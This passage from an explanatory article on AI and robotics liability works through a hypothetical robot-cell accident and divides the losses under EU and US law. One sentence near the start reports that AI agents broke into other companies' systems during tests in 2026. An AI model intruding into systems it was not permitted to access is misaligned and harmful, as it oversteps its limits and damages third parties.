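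The directive does have a gap where van Sparrentak wants a law to apply, because a maker is not liable for a product it neither placed on the market nor put into service. The gap drew attention in 2026, when AI agents broke into other companies' systems during tests. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI policy, says several members of Parliament think people and businesses are not protected enough from such experiments. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push in the United States to hold both makers and users of advanced models liable when the models are misused.

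The case for a new law is weaker for factories, because most robot cells use finished products whose makers can be sued. A short rule on evidence in claims against users would help more than a broad liability act, because it would give injured people access to the shift log and the images.

### Dividing €4 million

Suppose the accident at the biscuit plant happens a few years from now, and every product in the cell is new enough for the new directive to cover it. The worker's injury costs €1 million: €600,000 in medical expenses and lost earnings, and €400,000 for pain and suffering. The authorities close the line while they investigate, which costs the plant €3 million in lost profits and penalties owed to customers. The camera system and the cell are both defective.

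The following figures are also assumptions:

- Accident insurance or workers' compensation pays the worker €450,000 and can reclaim that sum from whoever is liable.
- A court assigns 40% of the blame to the provider, 20% to the integrator and 40% to the plant.
- The plant's contracts cap the provider's liability at one year's fees, €60,000, and the integrator's at the price of the installation, €250,000. Both companies owe the plant the full amount of the cap.
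- The worker can't sue the plant, and the other companies cannot make it share the cost of her injury.

In the EU, the provider and the integrator are each liable to the worker for the full €1 million, though she can collect it only once. The plant's carelessness does not reduce what they owe her. If the two companies split this amount in proportion to their shares of the blame, 40 to 20, the provider pays about €667,000 and the integrator about €333,000. This assumes that national law fully compensates her pain and suffering.

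In the United States, some states make each liable company pay the whole amount if necessary. In others, a company pays only its own share, and the jury can assign a share to an employer that nobody can sue. Under this second rule, the provider owes €400,000 and the integrator €200,000. The insurer reclaims its €450,000 from this €600,000, so the worker ends up with €450,000 from insurance and €150,000 from the lawsuit.

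| Who bears the loss | Injury: EU | Injury: US, full liability | Injury: US, own share only | Lost production: EU and US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | €667,000 | €667,000 | €400,000 | €60,000 |
| Integrator | €333,000 | €333,000 | €200,000 | €250,000 |
| Plant | €0 | €0 | €0 | €2,690,000 |
| Worker | €0 | €0 | €400,000 | – |
| Total | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 | €3,000,000 |

The table leaves out legal fees, which in American injury cases often take a third of the award, and any rise in the plant's insurance premiums. Some states reduce what the insurer can reclaim when the employer was at fault, which would leave the worker better off.

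Under the own-share rule, the provider and the integrator pay only for their own mistakes, which is fair to them. But the plant, as the employer, is 40% to blame, and that 40% of the loss falls on the worker with the broken shoulder, who is the worst person to bear it.

The cost of the lost production is divided in much the same way in the EU and the United States. The EU's Product Liability Directive does not cover this loss, and American courts generally leave purely financial losses from a defective product to the contract. The provider pays 2% of the cost, though it may have caused a large part of the stoppage.

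These results would change considerably under two other assumptions. If the integrator had gone out of business by the time of the judgment, the provider would have to pay the full €1 million in the EU. If the plant had signed a valid indemnity covering claims by its workers, it would have to reimburse the provider's €667,000. The plant would then bear about €3.36 million of the €4 million, including costs related to test results it never received.

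Even without an indemnity, the plant has a strong financial reason to prevent such an accident, because a closed line costs it far more than the worker's shoulder injury costs anyone. That reason disappears if the authorities let the line restart the next morning, because the plant would lose only a few hours' production and other companies would pay for the injury.
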